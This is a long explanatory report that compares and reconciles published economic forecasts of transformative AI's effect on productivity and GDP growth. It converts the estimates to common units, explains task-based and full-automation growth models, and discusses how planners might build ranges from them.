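# Combining divergent economic forecasts of transformative AI into planning ranges

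## The estimates, their units and what a planning range is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows whether or when it will arrive, and forecasts of economic growth over the next decade now differ far more than usual. In the lowest published estimates, AI adds less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to US productivity growth. In the highest, world output grows by about 30% a year and doubles in under three years. Governments, central banks and pension funds still have to choose a growth figure. Statisticians and central bankers have several ways of combining conflicting forecasts, such as averaging them or weighting the models behind them, but these methods depend on the forecasts measuring the same thing, and the published estimates of AI's effect mostly measure different things.

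AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) shows the trouble with comparing forecasts that differ in scope and units. Its chart projects US GDP using growth rates from models of the whole world, of 47 countries and of a generic advanced economy, and the gap between the forecasts by 2035 is about a quadrillion dollars. The essay also describes two well-known results, 0.71% and 18%, as 25-fold apart, but 0.71% is a total for ten years and 18% is a rate for a single year. With both as annual rates, the ratio is above 200.

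### The published numbers

Most of the low estimates follow the method of Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which multiplies the share of economic activity that AI can affect by the costs it saves there. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) applies this method for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university group that analyses US fiscal policy. A team at the OECD has produced a series of estimates, including *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), its follow-up *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), and *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026). *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) uses Acemoglu's method with more generous inputs, then makes a second estimate from the productivity waves that followed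 electricity and computers. Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs published an early and much-quoted figure in March 2023, and the bank's *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives a forecast with dates.

The high numbers come from growth models in which AI replaces most human labour. Korinek and Suh (2024) simulated one such model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, and the research organisation Epoch AI built another, described in *GATE* (2025). *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents three scenarios for 2030 that cover the range between the low and high estimates. This report takes Acemoglu's figure and GATE's 30% from *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025), a compilation of 14 estimates.

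GDP is the total output of an economy. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and its growth measures technical and organisational improvement. The last column is in percentage points, so a rise in growth from 2% to 2.5% appears as 0.5 points rather than 25%.

| Source | Quantity | Place | Period | Extra growth a year, points |
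|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP | US | next 10 years | at most 0.07 |
| Arnon, 2025 | TFP and GDP | US | to 2035 | 0.15 on average; 0.2 at the 2032 peak |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 | TFP | US | next 10 years | 0.25–0.6 |
| *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, 2025 | labour productivity | US, UK and similar | next 10 years | 0.4–1.3 |
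| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | TFP | US | next 10 years | up to 0.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, from tasks | TFP | advanced economies | next 10 years | 0.07–1.24, median 0.68 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024, from history | labour productivity | European and US precedents | next 10 years | 0.8–1.3 |
| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023 | labour productivity | US | 10 years following widespread adoption | just under 1.5 |
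| Goldman Sachs, dated forecast | GDP | US | by 2034 | 0.4 |
| Korinek and colleagues, 2026 | GDP | US | the year 2030, three scenarios | 0.4, 3.4 or 13.4 |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | GDP | generic advanced economy | after full automation, assumed within 20 years | about 16 (18 in total) |
| *GATE*, 2025 | world output | world | by 2035, default settings | about 27 (30 in total) |

### Where the units mislead

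A single economy can have three growth rates at once. In the version of the US economy that Korinek and colleagues use as their no-AI baseline, TFP grows at 1.0% a year, output per worker at 1.67% and GDP at 2.0%. The step from the third number to the second takes out growth in the labour force, 0.33%. The step from the second to the first takes out capital. When technology improves, investment becomes more worthwhile, firms add equipment, and each worker produces more for that reason too. If capital ends up growing as fast as output, then in the long run

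growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP ÷ labour's share of income.

With a labour share of 60%, a point of TFP growth becomes 1.67 points of labour productivity growth. The OECD team's 2024 result shows nearly the same ratio, since 0.25–0.6 points of TFP correspond to 0.4–0.9 points of labour productivity. The 0.9 in the 2026 paper is in TFP, so it is a different finding from the 0.9 at the top of the 2024 labour productivity range and would be about 1.4 in that unit. Measured in TFP throughout, the top of the team's range for the US rose from 0.6 in 2024 to 0.7 in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, a 2025 review by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, and then to 0.9 in the 2026 paper.

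The two measures can also diverge from year to year. US labour productivity has made solid gains recently while TFP growth has stayed modest, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*. A forecaster could therefore be right about one measure and wrong about the other.

The choice of country matters almost as much. In the OECD estimates, the gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50% below those in the US and UK, because finance and information services make up less of their economies and their firms adopt AI more slowly. The economist Jonathan Haskel finds a wider gap in the abstract of a talk, MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, with gains of as much as 1 percentage point a year in labour productivity growth in the US and about 0.3 in Europe.

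Extra growth is also different from total growth. Cunningham lists 18% and 30% in a column headed "excess growth", but both are totals. The business-as-usual economy in Korinek and Suh grows at about 2%, and world output has recently grown at about 3%. Subtracting this baseline growth hardly changes the high estimates, but the same mistake with a low estimate would turn a forecast of 2.1% total growth into a claim of 2.1 extra percentage points.

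A more serious confusion is over what each number represents. Korinek and Suh's 18% is the growth rate at the end of a scenario in which machines become able to do every human task within 20 years. They do not present it as a forecast for the next decade. GATE is a simulator in which users set the assumptions and an imaginary planner invests on everyone's behalf to maximise consumption over time. Cunningham records that its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he does not himself predict 30% average growth in the US over the next ten years. Goldman Sachs' 1.5 points apply to a decade that begins once adoption is widespread, at a date its analysts called hard to predict. When the bank's economists put dates on AI's contribution, they arrived at 0.4 points by 2034. Some rows in such compilations are not separate estimates. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central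 banks, assumed 1.5 points of extra productivity growth based on Goldman Sachs' figure and one other. Cunningham's table lists their simulated GDP path as an estimate of 2.5.

Peak rates also differ from averages. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4% in 2030 but by an average of 6.9% a year from 2024 to 2030, because nearly all of the acceleration comes after 2027. With GDP in 2024 set to 100, it reaches 149.3 in 2030.

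### Level effects and growth effects

A level effect is a one-time rise in output spread over some years, while a growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example of a level effect. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it, and once the market was saturated, output per hour stayed higher but no longer grew faster. Arnon's projection follows this pattern, with AI making US GDP 1.5% larger by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075, but permanently adding less than 0.04 percentage points to growth. Aghion and Bunel also call the gains they estimate transitory, but say AI that helps produce new ideas could raise growth permanently, by an amount they consider hard to quantify.

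Ten years of data may not be enough to distinguish a one-time gain in output from a permanent increase in growth. If AI raises output by 10% over a decade and then adds nothing, GDP stays about 10% above its old path. If AI instead raises annual growth from 2% to 3% permanently, GDP is also about 10% above its old path after ten years, but 34% above it after thirty. Planners can ignore the difference in a five-year budget but not in a pension fund.

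### One common unit: US GDP after ten years

If US GDP today is 100, ten years of growth at a rate *g* multiplies it by (1 + *g*)¹⁰, giving 122 at 2% a year, 128 at 2.5%, 163 at 5% and 619 at 20%. We assume 2% annual growth without AI.

Acemoglu's GDP figure, reported in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* as 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years, raises GDP from 122 to between 123 and 124. Arnon's 1.5% gives 124, so the two agree on GDP even though Arnon's TFP figure is twice Acemoglu's. The OECD team's 2024 range for labour productivity gives 127 to 133 if hours worked are unchanged. Aghion and Bunel's median of 0.68 points of TFP converts to about one point of labour productivity at a factor of 1.5, which brings GDP to 134. Goldman Sachs' conditional estimate of 1.5 points gives 141. Its dated forecast gives at most 127, and only if the full 0.4 points had applied from the first year.

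Ten years of 18% growth would raise an index of 100 to 523, and ten years of 30% growth would raise it to 1,379. These figures are upper limits that depend on misreading the rates as applying from the first year, since growth does not start at those rates in either model.

So the choice of unit accounts for a good part of the scatter among the low estimates but almost none of the gap between 141 and 500, which comes from assumptions about AI itself. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap largely to the high estimates assuming artificial general intelligence, a system able to learn almost any intellectual task a person can do, while the low ones consider only recent models. This is broadly right, but at least one low estimate also allows for improvement. Arnon assumes that the labour costs saved on each task will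 rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades.

The baseline growth rate deserves as much care as the AI effect. Official and private forecasters typically expect annual US GDP growth of 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a survey of economists, AI specialists and others. If GDP starts at 100, using 1.7% instead of 2.0% lowers it after ten years from 122 to 118. Neither Acemoglu's nor Arnon's estimate of the AI effect is large enough to make up that difference.

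### Who needs a planning range, and what it contains

Treasuries have the most obvious need for planning ranges. In the Brookings working paper *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, GDP growth has by far the largest effect of any variable on projected deficits. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reported a calculation in which productivity grows at 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade, and the US deficit in 2035 is 3.7% of GDP instead of the baseline 6.2%. An increase in productivity growth well within the range of the low estimates is therefore enough to change a country's fiscal position.

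Central banks need to know how fast the economy can grow without causing inflation. In *The Impact of AI on Productivity*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) write that knowing whether AI's impact is 10%, 1% or 0.1% is critical for monetary policy. Pension funds make promises over forty years, and power companies must decide now on plants that will run for decades. Demand for their power will depend on how much the economy grows and how much of that growth happens in data centres.

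AI Frontiers warns planners against averaging the extremes and recommends monitoring which economic mechanisms are at work. That is sensible advice for the next few years, but this year's budget still needs a growth number. The US Congressional Budget Office's February 2026 outlook already adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth for AI, as Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget* notes.

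A planning range replaces a single number with a low, a central and a high value of a quantity such as GDP growth, each with a stated probability. Planners base the budget or policy on those three values. The probabilities come from a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to every possible outcome. A percentile is a point on that distribution. If the 10th percentile of growth is 1.5%, growth has a 10% chance of being lower than that. A planner might use the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which leaves a 10% chance that growth falls below the range and a 10% chance that it rises above it.

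Hardly any of the ranges in the table are of this kind. The 0.4–1.3 points for the US and UK span three scenarios. Aghion and Bunel multiplied all their lowest inputs together to get 0.07 and all their highest to get 1.24. Korinek and colleagues say they attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Climate economists have the same problem. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) ran their model once with AI as a modest technology, which added 0.1°C of warming by 2100, and once with AI as a new industrial revolution, which added 0.8°C. The results show how much the warming depends on growth, but not how likely either case is.

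Many of the estimates are conditional forecasts, meaning they apply only if some assumption holds, such as rapid AI progress by 2030. To use one in a planning range, somebody has to supply the probability of the condition, which economic models do not provide. As an example with invented numbers, if growth would be 5% under rapid progress and 2% otherwise, and rapid progress has a 20% chance, expected growth is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.6%. At a 5% chance, it is 2.15%. The two results differ only because of the judgement about how likely rapid AI progress is.

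If people cannot agree even roughly on that probability, a planner can leave the outcome out of the range and treat it as a stress case that plans still have to be tested against. The main candidate is explosive growth, which means output growing at many times the recent rate. The literature often uses a figure of about 30% a year, but this report uses 15% or more.

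## Estimates built from tasks and cost savings

Most of the low estimates rest on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose legal drafting makes up 2% of an economy's costs and software makes it 30% cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.6% fewer resources, because 30% of 2% is 0.6%, and TFP rises by about the same amount. The calculation needs no information about how law firms work or who their clients are. In a competitive economy, the cost of an activity already reflects its value to the people who use it. Over the whole economy,

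TFP gain ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

The share is measured by GDP rather than by the number of tasks, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's. In the published version of *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the formula applies so long as AI works by cutting costs or raising productivity in individual tasks.

### When the approximation fails

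The theorem is a first-order approximation, so it uses today's cost shares and leaves out how they change as prices change. The omission hardly matters for small savings. If a task that makes up 10% of costs becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by between 1.0% and 1.1% under almost any assumption about how firms respond.

If the same task, which makes up 10% of costs, becomes 90% cheaper, the productivity gain depends on how firms respond. If they still need every other task in the same proportions, total costs fall from 100 to 91 and TFP rises by 10%. If they use so much more of the cheap task that its share of spending stays constant, the gain is 26%. If they can easily replace other tasks with the cheap one (an elasticity of substitution of 2), it reaches 90%. Multiplying the task's cost share by the saving gives 9%, close to the lowest of these three results. The formula is therefore reasonable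 for an AI that makes office work somewhat faster, but poor for one that makes it nearly free.

The method also fails where prices reflect value poorly, as under monopoly, and it leaves out new drugs and services, since nobody was paying for them before. A calculation with one fixed saving per task also omits any improvement after the switch to automation. A person's speed at a task changes little from one decade to the next, while the machine that takes it over may get better every year. Jones and Tonetti attribute most of the benefit of past automation to this later improvement rather than to the original switch.

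### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu's estimate uses four numbers. The first is the share of tasks exposed to AI, meaning tasks that AI could help people do much faster. Eloundou and colleagues had rated the tasks in a US government database of occupations for exposure, and their ratings imply that exposed tasks account for about 20% of GDP.

The second number is the share of exposed tasks in which AI will pay for itself within ten years. Acemoglu uses 23%, from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Svanberg and colleagues. Multiplying this by the 20% of tasks that are exposed gives 4.6% of tasks. In the remaining exposed tasks, the cost of putting AI in place may exceed the benefit, as Walsh explains in *A new look at the economics of AI*.

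The third number is the saving in labour costs, 27%. It is the average of two experiments, one that found a 14% gain among customer service staff and one that found a 40% gain in professional writing. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, with a 56% gain in programming, because its task was too narrowly defined. The last number is labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks, 0.57. Acemoglu assumes that AI saves workers' time but not the cost of their offices and equipment, so a 27% saving on labour is a 15.4% saving overall. The result is

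0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071,

or 0.71% over ten years. Later versions of the paper give 0.66%. The share of tasks and the 27% are the same in both, so the difference comes from the adjustment for labour's share, which works out at about 0.53 in the later versions. The change explains why some writers quote 0.07 percentage points a year and others 0.06.

Acemoglu then argues that even this estimate is too high. The experiments covered what he calls easy-to-learn tasks, where the link between action and outcome is simple and success is easy to measure. Much of the later use of AI will be in harder tasks, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough, where the right answer depends on context and feedback is poor. Allowing for these harder tasks brings his estimate of the ten-year gain below 0.53%.

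### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel keep the formula and the labour share but change everything else:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068,

which is 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The biggest change is in exposure, which triples the result. Their 60% comes from a study by Pizzinelli and colleagues that rates the abilities a job requires instead of its individual tasks. It is also the weakest of their inputs. The study does not measure shares of GDP, and Aghion and Bunel have to assume that these would be similar.

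Their case for raising the 23% to 50% is better. Svanberg and colleagues calculated what would be profitable at current prices, so keeping their figure for ten years assumes that AI will not get cheaper. Computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year. At that rate, Svanberg and colleagues' projections put the profitable share at around 50% after a decade, and at about 80% if costs halve every year. Raising the share to 50% multiplies the result by 2.2. The third change, a saving of 40% instead of 27%, multiplies it by 1.5 and comes mainly from putting the programming experiment back in.

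At the OECD, Filippucci and colleagues work sector by sector. For each sector, they multiply a 30% gain per task by the share of tasks exposed and the share of firms that adopt AI. They then combine the sectors in a model of the whole economy, in which

growth in TFP = sum over sectors of (weight × productivity gain) + Baumol effect.

A sector's weight is its sales divided by GDP. Because firms sell to one another, the weights add up to more than one, producing an input-output multiplier. For example, when software gets cheaper to make, the banks that buy it have lower costs too.

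The Baumol effect usually works in the opposite direction. A sector that becomes more productive lowers its prices, and if customers do not want much more of what it sells, its share of GDP shrinks. Slow-growing sectors then make up more of the economy and lower its average growth. Between 1995 and 2007, TFP in US computer and electronics manufacturing rose by around 800%, but the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

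In Filippucci, Gal and Schief's *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, keeping workers in the fast-growing sectors makes this drag worse. Those sectors would have to cut prices even further to sell the extra output, and the loss from lower prices is greater than the gain from having more workers there. Filippucci and colleagues found in 2026 that the drag stays small when workers and capital can move freely or when customers readily shift their spending towards what has become cheap.

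The OECD's 2024 paper, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, gives 0.25 points of TFP growth a year in its low scenario, which assumes 23% adoption and the AI capabilities of 2023. Its high scenario, with 40% adoption and more capable AI, gives 0.6. A less visible difference from Acemoglu's estimate is that the paper applies no labour share, because it treats time saved on a task as saving equipment and office space as well as labour. Its saving therefore stays at 30%, while Acemoglu's falls from 27% to 15%, and this choice alone nearly doubles the estimate. For office work, the OECD's approach seems reasonable over ten years, since someone who finishes a report in half the time also uses a desk and a computer for half as long. It is less convincing over two or three years, because a firm that has already signed a lease still has to pay for the office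 space.

International trade spreads the gains further. *AI meets trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues) adds trade to the model and finds that AI raises annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. These figures are not directly comparable with the TFP estimates, because real income also depends on a country's import and export prices.

Arnon's estimate for the Penn Wharton Budget Model starts from twice Acemoglu's exposure. According to Cunningham's summary, Arnon counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its tasks, and concludes that generative AI could substantially affect 40% of GDP. Arnon also uses the 23% from the computer vision study, and assumes that 40–50% of workers will use AI by the end of the first decade. The saving per task eventually reaches 40%, which gives a long-run gain of 0.40 × 0.23 × 0.40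 = 3.7%, matching Arnon's figure for 2075. Arnon's 1.5% gain by 2035 is consistent with adoption about half complete and savings of around a third.

Goldman Sachs' estimate can be put in the same form, although its economists do not use Hulten's theorem. They judged which of 39 types of work activity AI could perform, up to a set level of difficulty, and concluded that it could take over as much as a quarter of current work, not far above Acemoglu's 20%. The estimates differ much more in the next step, because Goldman's ten years begin once adoption is widespread and so its economists make no deduction for tasks in which AI is not yet profitable. Their 15% gain in labour productivity over the decade is equivalent to a TFP gain of about 9% if labour receives 60% of income. A gain of that size would be impossible with Acemoglu's 4.6% of tasks, even if AI did those tasks at no cost.

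The table compares the inputs. An asterisk marks figures calculated backward from the published results. For the OECD, the exposure column includes the input-output multiplier and any Baumol effect.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share of those in which AI is used | Saving per task | Labour share | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.57 | 0.7% |
| Arnon | 40% | about 12%* | about 33%* | not applied | 1.5% |
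| Filippucci and colleagues, low | 36%* | 23% | 30% | not applied | 2.5% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, high | 50%* | 40% | 30% | not applied | 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 0.57 | 6.8% |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 25% | 100% | 36%* | included in the saving | 9%* |

The saving per task varies least across the estimates, from 27% to 40%. Exposure varies threefold, and the share of exposed tasks in which firms use AI varies more than eightfold. Experiments on how much faster people work with AI get most of the attention, but they help estimate the saving per task, where there is already the least disagreement.

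Several estimates also share the same evidence. Acemoglu and Arnon both use the 23% from the computer vision study, and economists at the International Monetary Fund used it for Europe, along with Acemoglu's 20% and 27%. According to Cunningham, the IMF economists estimated a gain of about 1% over five years. Averaging these three estimates would count the computer vision study three times.

### Criticisms and Acemoglu's reply

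The most common criticism is that the inputs describe AI at an early date. Acemoglu's exposure ratings are for the language models of 2023, and the share of tasks he treats as profitable to automate reflects the costs of a different technology at a single moment. Using these inputs to forecast the following ten years assumes that later systems will be no better and no cheaper, which is hard to defend.

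A second criticism is that the formula leaves out some of the ways AI can raise productivity. Acemoglu's paper lists four, which the critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* takes as its starting point. AI can automate more tasks, help people with the tasks they keep, improve machines in tasks that are already automated, and create new tasks or products. The 0.7% estimate includes only the first two. Arnon acknowledges a similar gap in the Penn Wharton estimate, which allows for neither new products nor better quality.

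Faster research may be the most important omission. Aghion and Bunel point to AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and GNoME, which proposes new materials, as examples of AI helping to produce ideas. They therefore regard their own estimate as a lower bound, though the effect may be slow to arrive because millions of candidate materials are worth little until somebody makes and tests them. They also see a risk that could reduce the gains, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep out competitors. They think the dominance of similar companies helped end the productivity gains of the internet era early.

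Filippucci and colleagues note that earlier papers also understated productivity gains by treating a 40% cut in the time a task takes as a 40% gain. A worker who needs 40% less time can do 67% more tasks in an hour. On a consistent measure, the seven experiments they review show an average gain of 57% rather than 37%. The correction matters less for Acemoglu's result, which would rise from 0.71% to 0.84%. Hulten's theorem in its exact form uses logarithms, and in logarithms the two experiments behind his 27% figure average 32%.

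Acemoglu accepts part of the criticism. Walsh reports that he writes that his estimate would change considerably only if AI affected a larger fraction of tasks within ten years or became much better at making discoveries such as new materials and drugs. His doubts are about timing and direction. Companies have to spend money reorganising before they benefit, and investment in AI is concentrated in large firms, while small and medium-sized ones do many of the tasks it could help with. He believes much larger gains are possible if developers concentrate on reliable information for people such as electricians and nurses, but he does not see the industry doing this. He also warns that some of what AI adds to GDP could make people worse off, for example through more manipulative social media.

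Acemoglu and his critics largely agree on what would make his estimate wrong, but they disagree about whether it will happen within ten years. Newer evidence is more relevant to the fraction of tasks than to discoveries.

### Inputs that are now out of date

The 23% is now the most out of date. It relied on constant prices, and even the modest fall in computing costs that Aghion and Bunel assume raises it to 50%. Expectations of adoption have risen too. The OECD's 2024 paper assumed that 23% to 40% of firms would use AI after ten years. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* gives a range of 30% to about 60% for the US in 2034, with the low end based on the spread of electricity and the high end on the spread of mobile phones. Increasing adoption from 40% to 60% is enough by itself to raise the OECD's earlier upper estimate of 0.6 points a year to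 the 0.9 in its 2026 paper.

Current use is harder to measure because surveys measure different things. In late 2024, Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD reported official figures showing that only 5–15% of firms used AI, but the team looks for regular use in a firm's main activities. European Central Bank research summarised by Cunningham found that 75% of large firms in the euro area used AI, while fewer than a quarter of employees used it regularly. A forecaster who takes the share of firms as the adoption rate will get three times the productivity gain of one who takes the share of employees.

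The 20% for exposure is also too low, because it counts only what a language model could do by itself in 2023. When Eloundou and colleagues' ratings include software built around such models, the OECD team finds that up to 80% of tasks are exposed in the most affected industries, which include finance, software and professional services, and up to 30% in farming, mining and construction. Such software has since become common, so the higher ratings describe 2026 better.

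The saving per task looks the most up to date, since 27% is close to the 31% average Filippucci and colleagues find outside programming. But all seven of their experiments tested tools from 2020 to 2023. The largest gains are in programming, where the estimates are also the least precise. Better models should save more time, but researchers may have chosen to test AI where it works well, so the true saving could be higher or lower than these estimates.

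Acemoglu's formula produced the lowest well-known estimate, a ten-year gain of 0.7%, but it gives five to nine times as much with inputs that are still cautious. Raising the profitable share from 23% to 50% increases the gain to 1.5%. Also using Arnon's 40% for exposure brings it to 3.1%, and then raising the cost saving to 32% brings it to 3.6%, or 0.36 points a year. Removing the labour share as well, as the OECD's method does, gives 6.4%, or 0.64 points a year. None of these estimates includes gains from new products or faster research.

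Higher figures come from data on what people do with AI. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic applied the same accounting framework to records of Claude conversations and estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. Usage records are recent and cover real work. But people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, so the time saved on those tasks is a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

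The gain in GDP can be much larger than the gain from tasks alone once the rest of the economy has adjusted. Lennox and Dixon (2026) modeled the Australian economy with 45 industries and 97 occupations, in which each task can be done by a person, by a person with AI, or by machines. In the model, generative AI raises GDP by 29.8% in the long run, but only about a third of this comes from higher productivity in tasks. An estimate based only on Hulten's formula would miss most of the increase. Such a model doesn't specify when the long run arrives, so a planner cannot divide 29.8% by ten years to get an annual gain.

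### One framework for output, jobs and prices

Forecasts of output, employment and inflation usually come from separate models, so a planner who combines them may end up with numbers that cannot all be true. In a 2026 working paper, Verschuere and Cameron try to derive all three from one set of assumptions. Both work for Liminal Capital, a trading firm that they disclose may hold investments in AI companies.

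One estimate starts with the share of a job's tasks that AI can complete from start to finish, called workflow completeness. It ranges from about 12% in construction to 75% in customer service, with information, technology and finance at 68%. The rest of the job limits the gain, by a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If people must still do a fifth of the work, the whole job can get at most five times faster, however fast the AI is.

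Four rates then determine how fast the economy approaches this limit: how quickly AI becomes technically able to do tasks (innovation), firms give the tools to their staff (deployment), organisations redesign their work around them (adoption), and firms begin to replace workers instead of assisting them (displacement). Productivity depends mainly on adoption, while job losses depend mainly on displacement. Using four rates improves on a single adoption rate because it explains how AI can be widely deployed but hardly visible in national statistics.

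Verschuere and Cameron forecast that AI will add about $1.5 trillion to US output within five years and $2 trillion in the longer term, or roughly 5% and 6.5% of a GDP of a little over $30 trillion. AI would raise annual growth by about one percentage point for five years and add very little to it after that. They also expect about 20 million jobs to be lost and the price level to be 7–8% lower. Their long-run gain in output is close to Aghion and Bunel's ten-year gain in TFP, but most of it comes within five years.

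They argue that the effect has already begun. By their measure, the sectors most exposed to AI are 11 percentage points more productive than before 2022, and output is $642 billion, or about 2% of GDP, above its earlier trend. That is more than Acemoglu expected from a decade. This is the least secure of their findings, because technology and finance differ from construction in many ways besides exposure to AI, and the years since 2022 include the recovery from the pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates. A comparison across sectors cannot easily separate the effects of these differences and events from the effect of AI.

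Deriving every forecast from one set of assumptions makes the forecasts consistent, but a mistake in workflow completeness would then affect all of them. Verschuere and Cameron treat workflow completeness as a fixed limit that better models will not raise, because the remaining work is physical, restricted by regulation or dependent on personal relationships. Robots that could do physical work would raise the limit, and the gains grow when Filippucci and colleagues extend exposure to physical tasks in one of their scenarios.

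## Growth models in which AI replaces most labour

Saving more lets an economy build more machines, but it doesn't increase the number of workers. Each extra machine is worth less when nobody is free to operate it, so growth that comes only from saving gradually fades. The models behind the highest estimates remove this limit by having machines do the work themselves. Their output pays for more machines, and growth no longer depends on the size of the workforce. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) trace explosive growth in a range of standard models to this one mechanism, the ability to add AI workers much faster than human ones.

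### Tasks, machines and output

Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below some level of complexity. As long as workers are scarce, output is

Y = A × [Φ^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Φ)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Y is output, K is the stock of machines and other capital, L is the number of workers, Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, and A is the general level of technology. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above 1, firms can work around a shortage of one task by doing more of the others. If it is below 1, the tasks are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the others add to output. If σ is zero, firms need every task in fixed proportions,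 as a car needs four wheels.

Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5, which reduces the formula to

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L].

Here Φ²/K reflects the shortage of machines and (1 − Φ)²/L the shortage of people. The simulations start with Φ at 0.608, K at 4.6, L at 1 and A at 0.5. Doubling the machines at that point raises output by only 21%, because the number of people available for the other 39% of tasks stays the same.

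As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into those that remain. With the starting capital stock, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need once machines can do 82% of tasks. Some people then work alongside machines for the same return, and output becomes

Y = A × (K + L).

In these models, doubling a large stock of machines almost doubles output, however large the stock is. A shortage of workers no longer limits what additional machines can produce, so the diminishing returns that slow growth today disappear.

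### Where the 18% comes from

In such an economy, growth depends on how much of its output people put back into machines:

growth = s × A − δ,

where s is the share of output saved and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With A at 0.5, machines worth 100 produce 50 a year, and 10 of the 100 wear out. People in the model eventually save 56% of output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 18%. The same figure follows from their preferences:

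growth = (A − δ − ρ) ÷ η = (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 18%,

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and η is their reluctance to let consumption vary over time.

This calculation uses no measurements of AI. If people kept saving 26% of output, roughly the share the model needs at the start, growth would be 3% even with machines doing every task. The value of A matters as much, and halving it would cut growth from 18% to 5.5%. There is some reason to try a lower value, because capital is worth about two years of output at the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations but about four in the starting values of *GATE* ($450 trillion of capital and $110 trillion of output). Using GATE's default η of 1.45 would instead raise growth from 18% to 25%.

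The four scenarios differ in how complex human tasks are, which Korinek and Suh measure by the computation a machine needs to do them. The complexity that machines can handle rises exponentially in every scenario.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | no upper limit on complexity; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising |
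| Baseline AGI | an upper limit, which machines reach in 20 years | growth settles at 18%; wages collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | an upper limit, which machines reach in 5 years | growth takes off sooner; wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

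Whether growth is 2% or 18% therefore depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh argue that it does, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. They also note that a society might reserve some jobs for people, such as judges and priests, which would have the same effect as tasks too complex for any machine. The 20 and 5 years are assumptions taken from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023.

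### AI that does research

The 18% assumes that technology, A, never improves. To let AI improve it, Korinek and Suh add an equation for new ideas:

yearly improvement in A = A^θ × K_R^Γ × L_R^(1−Γ).

K_R and L_R are the machines and people doing research, and Γ is the share of research tasks that machines can do. The exponent θ describes how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. When θ is below 1, research has diminishing returns, meaning that each further 1% improvement in technology takes more work than the last. With θ at −1, for example, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to a quarter unless researchers or machines are added.

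Human researchers cannot multiply fast enough to outrun these diminishing returns for long, but machines might. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. In the model, growth keeps accelerating and output becomes infinite within a finite time once

Γ ÷ [(1 − Φ) × (1 − θ)] > 1.

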